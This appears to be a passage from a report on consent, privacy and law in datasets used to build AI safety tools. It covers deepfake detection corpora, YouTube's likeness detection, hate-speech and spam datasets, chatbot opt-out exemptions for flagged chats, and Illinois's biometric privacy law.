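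Another reply is that there are too many people to ask, which is probably true of a scraped collection as large as FFHQ. *When is it impractical to ask informed consent?*, a review of the medical literature, found that researchers call asking "impractical" for several reasons, including that there are too many people, that some can't be reached, that resources are lacking, or that asking would bias the results. The review separates the last reason from the rest, because a researcher may be able to ask everyone even if doing so skews the sample. It also treats impracticality as only one of three conditions for dropping consent, the others being that the risk is minimal and that the research has social value.

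Detection builders face an extra difficulty when they call consent impractical, because even if they can't ask these particular people, they could ask others. The DFDC dataset used paid actors, which shows that a builder with money can get consent on a large scale. "Impractical" therefore means expensive, which may be a fair reason for a small university team but is a poor one for a large company.

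The remaining consideration is the builder's good purpose, which could mean that using the recordings wrongs nobody, or that it wrongs people for a good enough reason. The difference matters because people who are wronged for a good reason may still be owed something. In Joel Feinberg's example, a hiker caught in a blizzard breaks into an empty cabin and burns the furniture to stay alive. Almost everyone thinks this is justified and that the hiker should then pay for the furniture.

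For de Ruiter, intent helps determine whether a fake is wrong, but a good intention doesn't cancel the person's objection. Kirkpatrick welcomes educational deepfakes only when the people in them have given permission. Porsdam Mann and colleagues are much more willing to go ahead without consent, but they still want to compensate people harmed by a leak, because everyone shares the benefits while only an unlucky few are harmed. So builders who make fakes without consent can probably hope, at best, that detection justifies the fakes. Even then, they still owe the people in them something afterwards, such as telling them, removing them when they ask, and making good any damage.

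Being told may matter even to people who would have agreed. *Let’s get the best quality research we can* describes group discussions about medical records in which every participant would have allowed researchers to use theirs if asked. They split evenly over use without asking, with half citing the greater good and half saying that informing people was a matter of courtesy. The groups were small and supported the health service they were discussing, so the result may not apply to face swaps.

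### What ethics boards review

Ethics boards usually never consider these questions. In the United States, boards apply the Common Rule, the federal policy on research involving people. It covers researchers who deal with a living person directly, or who obtain, use, analyse or generate "identifiable private information" about one. Most scraped material falls outside the rule because it doesn't count as private. Scheuerman and colleagues report that many boards don't regard scraping the public web as human-subjects research and exempt it from review.

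Review boards elsewhere can also decide that such work needs no approval. *Am I a Real or Fake Celebrity?* (Tariq, Jeon and Woo, 2021) tested commercial face-recognition services on 5,000 face images of 50 celebrities, taken from deepfake videos collected from the internet. The researchers consulted the board at their South Korean university, which told them they did not need approval because the videos were already online. They took other precautions, including keeping the work on one computer, excluding children and consulting a law professor. But the board's reason is odd for this material. The celebrities presumably did not post the deepfakes themselves, so the board exempted a new use of their faces from review because other people had already misused them.

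Researchers who submit to NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, fill in a checklist that covers risks to "study participants" and review-board approval. The checklist for *DevFD* (2025), a face-forgery detector, states that the paper involves no research with human subjects. *Adaptive Compression and Targeted Perturbation* (2026), on fake audio, says it needed no approval because it used public datasets. *Deep Learning for Deepfake Image Detection* (2026) also uses an existing dataset, but acknowledges that face datasets raise questions of consent and provenance.

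*XPlainVerse* (2026), a large benchmark of manipulated images, had review board approval covering the people who labelled the images and those who took part in a user study. The review did not cover the people in the real photographs, which the team took from five existing datasets and altered with editing software.

A board can also class a study as exempt, as Indiana University did for *A Marketplace for AI-Generated Adult Content and Deepfakes* (2026), which acknowledges that its data may show real people without their consent. Both an exemption and "approval not required" concern whether full review applies. Neither means that a board has weighed the ethics and found the work acceptable, though a reader could easily take them for approval.

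Andrews and colleagues argue that the rule rests on a mistake about risk. It comes from medical research, where the danger comes from what researchers do to participants, so existing public data seems almost harmless. With faces, much of the danger comes later, when someone combines the data with other sources or trains a different system on it. Boards may not weigh these wider social consequences. Without consent, people also lose what some writers consider their last defence against misuse. FFHQ lets people opt out, but those who don't know they are in it have no reason to try.

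Nishimura, writing about the US Defense Department, argues that no new law is needed. In her view, deepfake datasets, including those built for detection, already count as human-subjects research because they contain identifiable people, and agencies should treat them that way. She also points to dignity harms, such as the humiliation of seeing oneself made to say or do something in a deepfake. Her legal point is open to dispute, though she calls it indisputable, because the Common Rule covers identifiable private information and her summary leaves out the word "private".

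The word "generate" may support a better argument, because a builder who computes a voiceprint from a public video produces identifying information that was not public before. A board could accept that the video is public and still ask about the voiceprint. Some measuring would then come under review, but plain copying would not. It is doubtful whether a fake counts, since it is mostly false information about the person.

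The present rule also has some merit. Scheuerman and colleagues note that researchers also scrape websites to audit them, and that an outright ban on scraping could give too much power to the companies that run those sites. Requiring boards to review every use of public material could also slow these audits. Nishimura concedes that American detectors might fall behind if their builders gave up data that adversaries continue to use.

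Bringing datasets under the Common Rule would not stop people from putting them to new uses. On Nishimura's own reading of the rule, people can give broad consent at the start, and later users need not ask again. A company could record paid actors to train its detector, then sell the recordings to a government that wants to make deepfakes.

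## Asking people for consent

People can agree only to what they have been told about. Someone who signs a form that mentions recording a video but not cloning their voice has consented only to the video. Builders of safety tools therefore have to decide how much to explain, and two procedures in use in 2026 handle this differently. A university team paid strangers to let it make fakes of them, while YouTube asks people who want protection from deepfakes to supply their own faces.

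### Recording 496 people for BabelFake

Segna and colleagues recruited the BabelFake participants on Prolific. They ran a pilot and then three more rounds, with a separate study for each of the five languages. Nobody who had completed one study could join another. After the pilot, they aimed for 48% men, 48% women and 4% non-binary people, and accepted only participants whose main language was that of the study. The final group came from 45 countries and were aged 18 to 78.

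Participants recorded themselves at home through a website the team had built. After they read the consent form, the site checked their camera, microphone, framing and lighting. The instructions also told them to keep everyone else out of the picture. The team probably wanted clean video, but this rule also kept flatmates and children who hadn't consented out of the dataset.

The session took about 40 minutes. Participants read Aesop's fable "The North Wind and the Sun" in the study's language, along with sentences that covered the range of its sounds. They answered quick questions, told longer stories, read lines in different moods, and nodded, turned their heads or gestured on request. According to the form, they could make up their answers. They could also flag any passage they found inappropriate.

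The team paid participants in every country £9 an hour, the rate Prolific recommended. That is £6 each for forty minutes, or £2,976 for all 496 people, before Prolific's fees. The team collected 20,117 genuine clips, about ten minutes of footage per person. It then made 379,582 fakes lasting 1,240 hours, or about 765 clips and two and a half hours per participant. Because many of the fakes combine two participants, the average person's face or voice was used in more than 765 of them.

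The £6 pays for a participant's time, regardless of how many fakes the team makes or how long other researchers use them. It also buys far more in some of those 45 countries than in others, so some people would have found the offer harder to turn down.

These figures weaken the excuse that asking costs too much, at least for a few hundred people. Staff time and computing are extra, but a team that scrapes its videos pays for those too. Cost is a bigger obstacle for larger collections. At £6 a head, replacing the 70,000 photographs in FFHQ would cost up to £420,000, although posing for a photograph takes much less than 40 minutes.

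### What a participant could foresee

The form explains that deepfakes are videos altered to change a person's face, voice, expressions or words. It tells participants that the team will make "benign deepfake videos purely for academic purposes", with nothing misleading, harmful or inappropriate in them. Only vetted researchers will receive the data, under a licence that forbids them to use it commercially or pass it on. The form also states that somebody might break those terms, and that no safeguard is certain once the data has been shared. Participants can withdraw later, but the team guarantees their removal only from future releases.

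Someone who read all this would know that the team would make fakes of them, that researchers elsewhere would have copies, and that a leak was possible, but not how the team makes the fakes.

The software pairs each target with a demographically similar participant. In a face swap, the target gets the other person's face but keeps their own voice. For cloned speech, the software transcribes what the target said and generates the same words in another participant's cloned voice, so a person may be heard telling a stranger's anecdote in time with the stranger's lips.

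The form doesn't mention any of this mixing. It describes reading aloud as one of three kinds of recording but doesn't explain that the fable and the sentences are there to supply material for a voice clone. It also doesn't indicate how many fakes there are.

The number of fakes is probably the least serious omission. Someone who doesn't mind one bland fake has little reason to object to 765, except that more material could leak. The mixing of participants' faces and voices matters more, because a person might be happy to have their own video altered but dislike the thought of their face on a stranger's body. Two extra sentences would deal with most of this by saying that the team swaps faces and cloned voices between participants and that each person will contribute to several hundred clips.

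The team's design helps it keep its promise of benign content. The cloned voices repeat what participants said or read in answer to neutral prompts, and the team had run the emotional reading passages through a hate-speech detector.

But the promise covers only the fakes that Segna and colleagues make. Approved researchers also receive the genuine recordings, and could use newer software to make new fakes. The data-use agreement forbids misuse of participants' identities and recordings, which should rule out the worst of these fakes. Participants still can't learn from the form whether other teams may make any fakes of them.

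### Enrolling a face with YouTube

YouTube's likeness detection tool searches new uploads for videos in which AI appears to have altered or generated an enrolled person's face, so it protects the same people who supply its data. According to *Likeness detection* (Rijo, 2026), YouTube built the tool with a talent agency and opened it to members of its Partner Program in October 2025. A pilot for politicians, officials and journalists followed in March 2026, and by May every creator aged 18 or over could enrol, though not in every country.

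According to YouTube's help page, the owner or manager of a channel opens the "Likeness" page in YouTube Studio, the site for managing channels, and agrees to YouTube "using biometric technology to search for your likeness". They then submit a government-issued identity document and a short selfie video. Checking these can take five days.

YouTube computes a template, a numerical description of the person's face, from the selfie and from images of their face in their own uploads. Its software compares every new upload with the stored templates once and puts possible matches in a queue. The enrolled person can then ask for a video to be removed or leave it up. Rijo explains that since August 2026 they have also been able to make a likeness claim that blocks a video completely. The uploader can dispute the claim, for example by saying that the person explicitly consented.

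YouTube keeps the selfie video, the template and the person's legal name for up to three years from the last time they signed in, so the period never ends for someone who signs in every week. Turning the tool off deletes all three items, but Google also stores details from the identity document in the person's payments profile, and the person has to delete those details separately.

If several people enrol through one channel, their legal names appear beside the matches on the review page, where everyone with access can see them. Staff who handle a removal request may see a still from the selfie.

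Creators can tick a separate box to let YouTube use their templates to improve its detection models. They can have the protection without contributing to the training data, and can untick the box later without leaving the tool. This is better than a single button for both, although YouTube doesn't explain what happens to a model already trained on someone's template.

The more a person needs the tool, the less free the main choice is. Mikhail Varshavski, a physician with more than 14 million subscribers, uses it to review dozens of AI-manipulated videos a week, according to CNBC's *YouTube’s new AI deepfake tracking tool is alarming experts and creators* (2025). He could look for fakes by hand or pay a private company to do it, but neither is a good substitute for a free search of the whole site.

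Creators who accept the terms also let YouTube process the audio in their uploads so that it can search for their voice, and YouTube may later ask them for a voice sample. According to the same help page, the tool matches only faces, so creators who enrolled under this wording agreed to have their voices measured before any voice search existed.

YouTube is introducing the voice search in stages. In September 2026, it announced that it would add speaking voices later in the year to make matches more accurate (Stout, 2026, *Made on YouTube 2026*). On 4 December, Diab (2026) announced the launch of a separate tool that finds imitations of participating artists' singing voices in *How we're protecting and rewarding artists as AI changes music*.

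YouTube did at least tell people about voice before measuring it. But the help page describes a single agreement for face and voice, with no way to accept the face search and refuse the use of voice. A creator who never speaks on camera, or who dubs their videos with someone else's voice, might have good reason to want that choice.

### Scanning people who never enrolled

To find one creator's face in a new video, the software has to examine every face in it. YouTube confirms that it scans everyone who appears, "including adults and children". It discards the data at once if a face doesn't match an enrolled creator, and says the tool can't identify anyone else.

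YouTube relies on consent for enrolled creators. For everyone else, it relies on "legitimate interests", a legal ground that doesn't require asking them. Asking would be unworkable because YouTube would have to identify and contact every passer-by in every video, which would intrude on them far more than a scan it immediately discards.

Still, the scan measures the faces of people in the background to protect someone else, and some of those people can't get the same protection. Children in the background, for example, can't enrol, so their parents would have to find a fake themselves and report it through the ordinary privacy complaint process.

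BabelFake's builders could avoid recording people who hadn't consented by telling participants to sit alone. The builder of a tool that searches other people's videos can't control who appears in them, and has to rely on limits such as deleting scans immediately. Those limits protect people only as long as the company follows them, which is hard for outsiders to check.

### Google's privacy policy and the avatar notice

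In December 2025, intellectual property experts told CNBC that the tool's sign-up terms left room for misuse because they tied it to Google's general privacy policy. That policy lets Google use public content, including biometric information, "to help train Google's AI models and build products and features". YouTube replied that Google had never trained AI models on creators' biometric data. YouTube said it used the tool's data only to check identities and run the tool, and that it would consider clearer wording at sign-up but would not change the underlying policy.

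The two critics CNBC named, Dan Neely of Vermillio and Luke Arrigoni of Loti, both said they wouldn't currently advise clients to enrol. Their companies sell likeness protection, so they have a commercial interest, but their complaint doesn't depend on it. If a company's terms allow something it has chosen not to do, it can later change its mind, and the people who accepted the terms will already have agreed.

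The complaint is weaker for the selfie video. The sentence the experts quoted is about public content, and a selfie sent in for an identity check isn't public. The complaint fits creators' published videos better, but Google can use those whether or not their creators enrol in likeness detection. CNBC had reported in July 2025 that Google trained Veo 3, its video generator, on a subset of the more than 20 billion videos on YouTube.

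YouTube's help page is now more specific than the policy. It says Google doesn't train its generative models on the data people submit for likeness detection unless they consent, and uses that data to improve the detection models only if they tick the separate checkbox.

YouTube lets adults make an avatar, a digital double for generating videos of themselves, from a "live selfie" recording of their face and voice. According to the feature's privacy notice, YouTube doesn't train generative models on these recordings, "except to address abuse or harm", and may use them to improve safety and security across its services, "including AI safety".

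This is a safety exemption, a clause that relaxes consent requirements when data is used for security or to prevent abuse. The notice doesn't define "abuse" or "harm". YouTube could presumably rely on the clause to train a generator to refuse requests for fakes of real people, which few avatar owners would mind. It might also cover making fakes of those owners to train a detector, which some people would strongly object to.

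A creator who enrols in likeness detection gets a separate choice about improving detection models, but the notice gives people who make avatars no such choice about safety work. The storage rule for avatar recordings is better than the one for face templates, because YouTube deletes the recordings after the owner has gone three years without using them, even if the owner still uses YouTube in other ways.

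### What a consent form has to name

Other builders who paid people asked them for different things. The actors in Meta's DFDC dataset agreed to have their faces manipulated, while DeepSpeak's participants also supplied speech for voice clones. The people in Sony's FHIBE photo dataset were paid and agreed to be photographed so that image software could be tested for bias. A builder couldn't treat that agreement as permission for face swaps.

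In each case the word "consented" is true, but it means something different. A useful form has to name six things: measuring, faking, voice cloning, reuse, release and withdrawal. BabelFake and YouTube each cover some of them well:

| What people need to know | BabelFake | YouTube likeness detection |
|---|---|---|
| Measuring | Lists recordings, personal details and device details, but no face or voice measurements | Names biometric technology, a face template and voice processing |
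| Faking | Promises benign fakes, without a number or any mention of mixing participants | Describes no fakes made from enrolled people |
| Voice cloning | Mentions only that deepfakes can change a voice | Describes voice search, not cloning |
| Reuse | Academic, non-commercial research | Improving detection models, with separate consent |
| Release | Vetted researchers, on request | Kept by YouTube, with names and stills visible to some other people |
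| Withdrawal | At any time, but guaranteed only for future releases | At any time, with deletion of the selfie, name and template |

Measuring needs its own line on the consent form because a person can agree to be seen without agreeing to become searchable. Voice cloning also needs its own line because a cloned voice can be used to say anything, whereas a face swap keeps the target's original words and movements. Consent to a face swap therefore doesn't cover voice cloning.

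Reuse and release are easy to confuse. A builder might reuse a recording by keeping it on its own servers for ten years and using it in five products, or release it to 200 laboratories that all study the same question. Many people would accept one and refuse the other. The avatar notice is fairly clear about release, since YouTube promises not to sell the recordings, but vague about reuse.

A consent form can describe the kinds of act it permits (swapping faces, moving lips, cloning a voice to say new sentences) and who may carry them out, rather than name specific software, since it can't name programs that don't exist yet. Only three of the generation methods in BabelFake are older than 2025, and in a few years other researchers will want to try newer ones on the same faces. If the form permits face swapping, the old consent covers a new program for it, but a new kind of act requires a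 new request.

A consent form that covers everything may grow so long that nobody reads it. Benn's doubt about website terms applies here too, and crowd workers paid for 40 minutes have good reason to scroll past the text and start the task. Separate tick boxes for the uses people are most likely to refuse would probably help more than further explanation.

Tick boxes that let participants refuse voice cloning can leave the builder with incomplete data. BabelFake compares the same video methods with real and cloned voices, and that comparison would be missing the cloned-voice videos of anyone who refused. A builder who needs every combination can make cloning a condition of taking part, as long as people learn this before they start recording.

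### Claims of consent that fail a check

Builders who reuse a dataset often repeat what they believe the people in it consented to, and that belief can be wrong. They can check it against the account of how the recordings were first collected.

In *Hybrid Deepfake Detection Utilizing MLP and LSTM*, Mallet, Krueger and colleagues (2023) trained a detector on 140k Real and Fake Faces, a public collection whose 70,000 real faces come from FFHQ. They write that the FFHQ images "were captured with consent from the users". Mallet, Pryor and colleagues (2023) make the same claim about the same photographs in *Deepfake Detection Analyzing Hybrid Dataset Utilizing CNN and SVM*.

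But the makers of FFHQ scraped its photographs from Flickr without asking the people in them. "Users" may mean the Flickr members who posted the photographs under permissive licences, which cover only copyright.

Both papers also state that the researchers used no face, real or synthetic, without permission. The synthetic faces came from StyleGAN, which learned from photographs of real people, most likely the same ones from Flickr. The paper with Krueger instead credits the synthetic faces to the Deepfake Detection Challenge dataset, which includes paid actors. A reader who followed that reference would find evidence of consent from those actors rather than from the people whose photographs trained StyleGAN.

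DeeperForensics-1.0 claims consent but overlooks the strangers in the YouTube videos it took from FaceForensics++. Google later added footage of paid actors to FaceForensics++, but those actors can't consent on the strangers' behalf.

Reddy and Das are more careful about the same videos. They don't claim consent for the two million partial fakes in RLDF, only that they followed the academic licence of FaceForensics++ and that "no new identities were collected". But a licence can pass on only the permissions its issuer has, and the FaceForensics++ team never had the YouTubers' permission to fake them. Although RLDF added no new people, it contains new fakes of people who were already in the data.

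A paper can also misdescribe consent that was properly obtained. In setting out their dataset's aims, Segna and colleagues write that participants agreed to the "public release" of their recordings for research. The consent form limited access to vetted researchers, and the paper later confirms that the data won't go on the open web. The team appears to be honoring that limit, but someone who read only the earlier passage could reasonably conclude that participants had agreed to let anyone download their recordings.

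People can also easily mistake an ethics board's approval for consent. Segna and colleagues list the two separately in their comparison of multilingual datasets, and one dataset, ILLUSION, has approval but not consent.

Even if everyone in a dataset consented, a tool tested on it may have been trained on other people's recordings. SpeechForensics, the detector that did best on BabelFake, was trained on two older collections. One of them was VoxCeleb2, which its makers gathered from YouTube videos of celebrities. A company could truthfully advertise that it had tested such a detector only on people who agreed, without mentioning the people whose recordings were used to train it.

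## Using people's posts, emails and chats

Someone building a safety tool can usually tell whom to ask for consent to use a video. An abusive post may carry only a username, which its author may have chosen so that strangers couldn't find them. Asking that author to sign a consent form would mean asking them to give up their anonymity. The law also protects writers less, because rights over a person's likeness cover their face or voice but rarely cover their writing.

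Deleting a writer's name doesn't reliably hide who they are. In *On the Feasibility of Internet-Scale Author Identification* (2012), Narayanan, Paskov and colleagues trained software on the writing habits of 100,000 bloggers, such as how often each used common words and punctuation marks. Given anonymous text by one of them, the software picked the right blogger more than 20% of the time. A patient reader may also be able to identify someone from what they write about, such as a night shift, a rare illness and a small town mentioned in three different posts.

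Language models can now cheaply identify people from what they write under pseudonyms. In *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs* (2026), Lermen, Paleka and colleagues used them to pick out identifying details in pseudonymous accounts and search for the same person elsewhere. Their method found up to 68% of the true matches with 90% of its guesses correct, while the best older method found almost none.

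### Posts, and lists of post IDs

A hate-speech filter learns from posts that people have labelled as hateful or harmless. Davidson, Warmsley and colleagues (2017) labelled about 25,000 tweets for *Automated Hate Speech Detection and the Problem of Offensive Language* and published the tweets' text. If a user later deletes one of those tweets from Twitter, its text remains in the dataset.

Waseem and Hovy (2016), in *Hateful Symbols or Hateful People?*, published their labels with only the ID number of each tweet. Anyone who wants the text has to send the numbers to Twitter (now X), which returns the posts that are still up. If a user deletes a post or closes their account, the post drops out of every later download. The user has in effect withdrawn it without knowing that the dataset exists. Deletion doesn't affect copies that other teams have already downloaded or filters they have already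 trained.

The drawback of sharing a dataset as a list of post ID numbers is that it loses posts over time. Two teams that download it a year apart get different posts, so neither can exactly repeat the other's results, and one team's filter may score better only because its test was easier. X also ended free access for researchers in 2023, which makes it harder to retrieve the posts from their ID numbers.

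The effect of losing posts from a dataset depends on which posts disappear. For *A Longitudinal Assessment of the Persistence of Twitter Datasets*, Zubiaga (2018) re-downloaded 30 collections of tweets, some of them four years old. The older collections had lost more tweets, but the remaining text still resembled the original fairly well.

That is less reassuring for hate speech. Platforms remove hateful posts and suspend the people who write them, so the worst examples probably disappear first. Waseem and Hovy's dataset is especially vulnerable to this because nine accounts wrote all 1,972 of the tweets labelled racist, so a few suspensions could remove most of that category.

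A builder could keep the full text on a private server and test other people's filters there, which would make results repeatable. But if an author deleted a post, the copy would stay on the server unless the builder kept checking which posts were still online.

### What people who post think about it

In July 2016, 268 people with public Twitter accounts, most of them American, answered a paid survey about academic research on tweets. About 61% hadn't known that researchers used tweets, and 65% thought researchers shouldn't do so without permission. But only 14% said they would refuse if a university researcher asked to use their tweets, while 53% would agree and the rest said it would depend on the study.

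Their discomfort varied a great deal with the details:

| If a researcher used one of their tweets and... | Uncomfortable |
|---|---|
| only a computer program analysed it | 17% |
| it was one among millions | 21% |
| researchers read it | 37% |
| it was one among a few dozen | 47% |
| they had since deleted it | 64% |
| nobody told them | 67% |

The first two rows offer builders only partial reassurance. A filter is software trained on many posts, but human labellers usually read every post first, and nobody tells the people who wrote them. The figure for deleted tweets is a good argument for distributing tweet IDs. The survey asked about scientists, and people may feel differently about a company's product or about having their own post used as an example of hate.

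In later interviews, Black Twitter users advised researchers to get to know a community before studying it. That advice applies to building hate-speech filters, because an outsider can easily mislabel a joke between friends. Scheuerman and colleagues cite a survey by Zimmer and Logan on using public data to predict suicide risk, which suggested that people may worry about machine learning in particular. None of these studies measured what people think about training a safety tool, so the 2016 figures are only a rough guide.

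### The Enron emails

Developers of spam filters need ordinary email to compare with spam, but few people publish theirs. The emails of Enron's employees became public without the employees choosing to publish them. The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) had obtained the messages while investigating American energy markets after the company collapsed.

According to FERC's *3rd order on re-release of data removed from public accessibility* (2004), the commission asked companies and individuals to specify by 24 March 2003 what it should hold back. One company did so, but Enron did not. FERC released the remaining information on 26 March, and two days later Enron filed the first of seven motions to take parts of it down. Employees also called the commission's hotline, worried about their personal information being online, and staff met their requests as quickly as they could.

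Researchers mostly use a version of the Enron emails distributed by the computer scientist William Cohen, with about half a million messages from some 150 people. The Library of Congress' catalogue entry for the *Enron Email Dataset* (2015) quotes a note from Cohen explaining that some messages are missing "due to requests from affected employees". The Library downloaded its copy in January 2019, so it would still have any message Cohen deleted after that.

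Builders have since made smaller collections from the Enron emails. WAC Clearinghouse's *About the Corpus* lists one that sorts a subset into spam and genuine mail. It originated in *Spam Filtering with Naive Bayes* (2006), for which Metsis, Androutsopoulos and Paliouras combined 16,545 genuine messages from six employees' mailboxes with 17,171 spam messages from other sources. Builders of phishing detectors also often use Enron mail as their harmless examples, so the people most exposed by such a dataset are those who sent nothing harmful.

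Removal on request works only for people who know what is in the files. EDRM, a group that develops standards for electronic evidence, distributed another version of the Enron emails. *Nuix and EDRM republish Enron data set* (2013) reports that two consultants, Matthew Westwood-Hill and Ady Cassidy, searched it a decade after the emails' release and found more than 10,000 items with private information. Sixty items contained credit card numbers, and some of these were contact lists with hundreds of cards each. Another 572 contained Social Security or other national identity numbers, and 532 dealt with highly personal matters such as illness or legal trouble.

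Someone whose card number was in a colleague's contact list had no reason to call a hotline. EDRM has since withdrawn its two earlier versions of the dataset and offers only the cleaned one, according to EnronData's *EDRM Enron Email Dataset*.

### Chats that users agreed to release

Users gave some form of agreement for two large collections of chatbot conversations. For *WildChat* (2024), Zhao, Ren and colleagues gave people free access to OpenAI's models if they opted in to having their chats collected, and gathered a million conversations. Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023) collected another million for *LMSYS-Chat-1M* from public websites where anyone could try 25 models. Visitors had to accept terms that allowed the team to release what they typed.

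WildChat's arrangement is the clearer of the two because it openly offered the service in exchange for users' chats. People came to the other site to try chatbots, and the permission to use their chats was in the conditions of use. Neither group could have foreseen every later use, which matters because both collections contain a good deal of sexual and abusive material. Zheng and colleagues deliberately kept the unsafe conversations, using some to train a moderation model and others to test chatbots against prompts designed to get round their safeguards.

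Both teams removed personal details with software. Zheng and colleagues replaced names with numbered placeholders. The WildChat team also replaced each internet address with a hash, a short code computed from it. The hash hides the address, but chats from the same address carry the same hash, so a reader can group them and learn more about the person than any single chat reveals.

Software that looks for names and phone numbers misses other sensitive details. In *Trust No Bot* (2024), Mireshghallah, Antoniak and colleagues found detailed sexual preferences and drug habits in WildChat conversations. They also found personally identifiable information in 48% of translation requests and 16% of code-editing requests. People who want a letter translated paste in the whole letter, which someone else may have written.

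### Student essays

AI-text detectors need human writing for comparison, and student essays are a common choice because teachers are among the main customers. *GPT detectors are biased against non-native English writers* (Liang, Yuksekgonul and colleagues, 2023) tested seven detectors on 91 essays written for the TOEFL, an English test for foreign students. On average, the detectors wrongly labelled about 61% of these essays as AI-generated, but they made few such mistakes on 88 essays by American eighth-graders.

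Measuring this required real essays by people writing in a second language. Without them, students could have faced false accusations of cheating with no evidence to challenge them. This case is perhaps the best argument in this area for using people's writing.

The TOEFL essays came from a Chinese educational forum, where people had posted them for other reasons. The American essays came from a collection that the Hewlett Foundation had released for a competition in automatic marking. The collection's makers replaced names and places with placeholders, which protects the children's identities fairly well but isn't the same as asking them or their parents about AI detection. A builder who wants new essays can ask through schools, which know who their students are.

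### Flagged chats after an opt-out

Chatbot companies can build safety filters from their own users' chats, so they don't need to collect essays or tweets. Most let users opt out of having their chats used to train models, but companies differ on whether the opt-out still applies once a safety system has flagged a chat. The quotations below come from Anthropic's *Consumer Terms of Service* (2025), OpenAI's *How your data is used to improve model performance* and Google's *Gemini Apps Privacy Notice* (2026) with its questions and answers.

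| Company | Operative words | Can a flagged chat train safety systems after an opt-out? |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | "Even if you opt out, we will use Materials for model training when" they are "flagged for safety review" | Yes |
| OpenAI | "new conversations will not be used to train our models" | Apparently not, though "models" may not include safety classifiers |
| Google | "won't be used to train our AI models", but still used to "help protect Google, our users and the public" | Possibly |

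Anthropic's exemption is the most explicit and the broadest. Its October 2025 terms allow training on flagged chats to detect harmful content, enforce its policies or "advance our safety research". They don't limit which models it may train, so they don't rule out training Claude itself. Anthropic's *Is my data used for model training?* gives a narrower example, "training models for use by our Safeguards team". A user who read only that page might think that a flagged chat could train a filter but never Claude.

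Before it introduced the opt-out, Anthropic promised in its terms not to train on users' private material except for feedback and flagged chats, and mentioned models for its trust and safety team. Wheeler (2025) records in *Claude.ai switches to opt-out consent model for personal data usage* that the company then moved ordinary chats from opt-in to opt-out and kept the exception for safety review. Anthropic keeps flagged chats for up to two years and their classifier scores for up to seven.

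OpenAI makes an exception for feedback, such as a thumbs-up, but mentions none for safety. It is unclear whether the word "models" covers safety classifiers. OpenAI's *US privacy policy* (2026) gives "the models that power ChatGPT" as its example of what the company trains, and a separate classifier arguably doesn't power ChatGPT. OpenAI does use classifiers to find violations, according to its *Transparency & content moderation* (2026), but it doesn't explain what it trains them on.

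OpenAI also sends portions of users' content to contractors "for data annotation and safety purposes". Annotation often means labelling examples for training, but it can also mean checking how well a filter works. OpenAI's *Europe privacy policy* (2026) makes training depend on whether the user has it enabled, and lists preventing misuse as a separate purpose. Its examples of preventing misuse include monitoring sign-ins and keeping records of accounts that broke the rules, but not training. The natural reading is that opting out of training covers flagged chats too, but OpenAI doesn't say so explicitly.

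Google's position on safety classifiers is less clear. When users turn off the "Keep activity" setting, Google promises not to train its AI models on their future chats unless they send feedback. It still uses those chats for protection, with help from human reviewers. The legal grounds that Google has to list for people in the EU and the UK include protecting people from harm, and one example it gives is "updating safety classifiers and model filters". That list covers Gemini users' information in general and doesn't separate out people who have turned the setting off. If classifiers count as AI models, the promise rules out training them on these chats; otherwise, Google seems to have left itself room to do so.

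Google keeps these chats with the user's account for 72 hours, though it may keep some data longer to prevent abuse. Its settings also don't stop it from anonymising chats and using the resulting data to improve its services. This may concern people because text is hard to anonymise.

There is a decent case for an exemption. People trying to misuse a chatbot have good reason to opt out, and a filter trained without their chats would learn mostly from amateurs' attempts. YouTube's exception for abuse or harm in its avatar notice presumably has a similar purpose. But a filter can also flag innocent chats. Suppose, for illustration, that one chat in 1,000 is real misuse, and that a filter catches 90% of misuse and wrongly flags 1% of everything else. In a million chats, it would flag 900 real cases and 9,990 innocent ones. About 92% of the flagged chats would come from people who had done nothing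 wrong, perhaps novelists, nurses or people describing abuse they had suffered.

Innocent chats flagged by mistake are useful for training a filter, which has to learn not to flag them. They may also be among the most private things anyone types. A narrower exemption could let a company use flagged chats to train only its filters, and only after a reviewer had confirmed the misuse. The company would need separate permission to use the false alarms. Unless enough of the people who wrote them agreed, filters would be somewhat less accurate on the innocent chats they tend to get wrong.

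No version of the opt-out helps someone whose message a friend pasted into a chat. Anthropic requires users to confirm that they have the necessary rights to what they submit, but the friend can confirm this without asking the person who wrote the message. European law gives some of these people a right to erasure, though they would first have to learn that the chat exists.

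## Checking biometric privacy laws in the United States

Illinois and Texas both restrict measuring people's faces and voices, but neither state's law protects their writing. Either law can apply to someone who builds a detection dataset. Texas exempts most safety tools, but Illinois has no exemption for safety or research, so companies sued there have had to find other defences.

### The Illinois checklist

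Illinois's *Biometric Information Privacy Act* (BIPA, 2008) applies to any "private entity", which can be a company, a club or one person working alone. It doesn't require a commercial purpose, so a hobbyist who builds a dataset at home has the same duties as a large company.

| Item to check | Illinois rule |
|---|---|
| Private entity | Individuals and private organisations must comply. Government agencies in Illinois don't have to, and nor do their contractors while working for them. |
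| Biometric identifier | A retina or iris scan, fingerprint, voiceprint, or scan of hand or face geometry. The law also covers information based on one of these and used to identify someone. |
| Notice | Before collecting, the builder must tell each person in writing what it is collecting, why, and for how long. |
| Written release | Each person must agree in writing. An electronic signature is enough. |
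| Retention policy | The builder must publish one, and destroy the data when its purpose is met or within three years of the person's last contact, whichever comes first. |
| Selling | The builder may not sell, lease, trade or otherwise profit from the data. Consent makes no difference. |
| Passing on | The builder needs consent, with exceptions for legal orders and for financial transactions the person asked for. |
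| Security | The builder must take reasonable care, and protect the data at least as well as its other confidential information. |
| Exemptions | Financial institutions under federal privacy rules, and several kinds of medical data. |
| Damages | $1,000 for a negligent violation and $5,000 for an intentional or reckless one, or the actual loss if that is greater, plus legal fees. |

The law directly regulates only measuring, not copying or faking. Its definition of an identifier excludes photographs and writing samples, so a builder can copy a portrait without the law applying. Narayanan and colleagues' software recognised bloggers by their writing habits, and those bloggers would also have no claim under the law.

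Biometric privacy laws can apply indirectly to faking a person's voice. Voice-cloning software that needs only a few seconds of speech usually starts by turning that speech into a list of numbers describing the speaker, and a court might well consider that list a voiceprint.

A builder who reuses someone else's dataset has to check whether it contains biometric identifiers. The duty to get a release applies to anyone who buys or "otherwise obtain[s]" an identifier, so a laboratory that downloads a file of voiceprints needs a release from each speaker. If it downloads only recordings, the duty begins when it makes voiceprints from them.

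Ordinary consent forms can fail to meet biometric privacy laws. BabelFake's form mentions deepfakes but not the measurement of faces or voices. If a company in Illinois used the same wording and then computed voiceprints, it would not have given the notice the law requires, even if participants had signed the form willingly.

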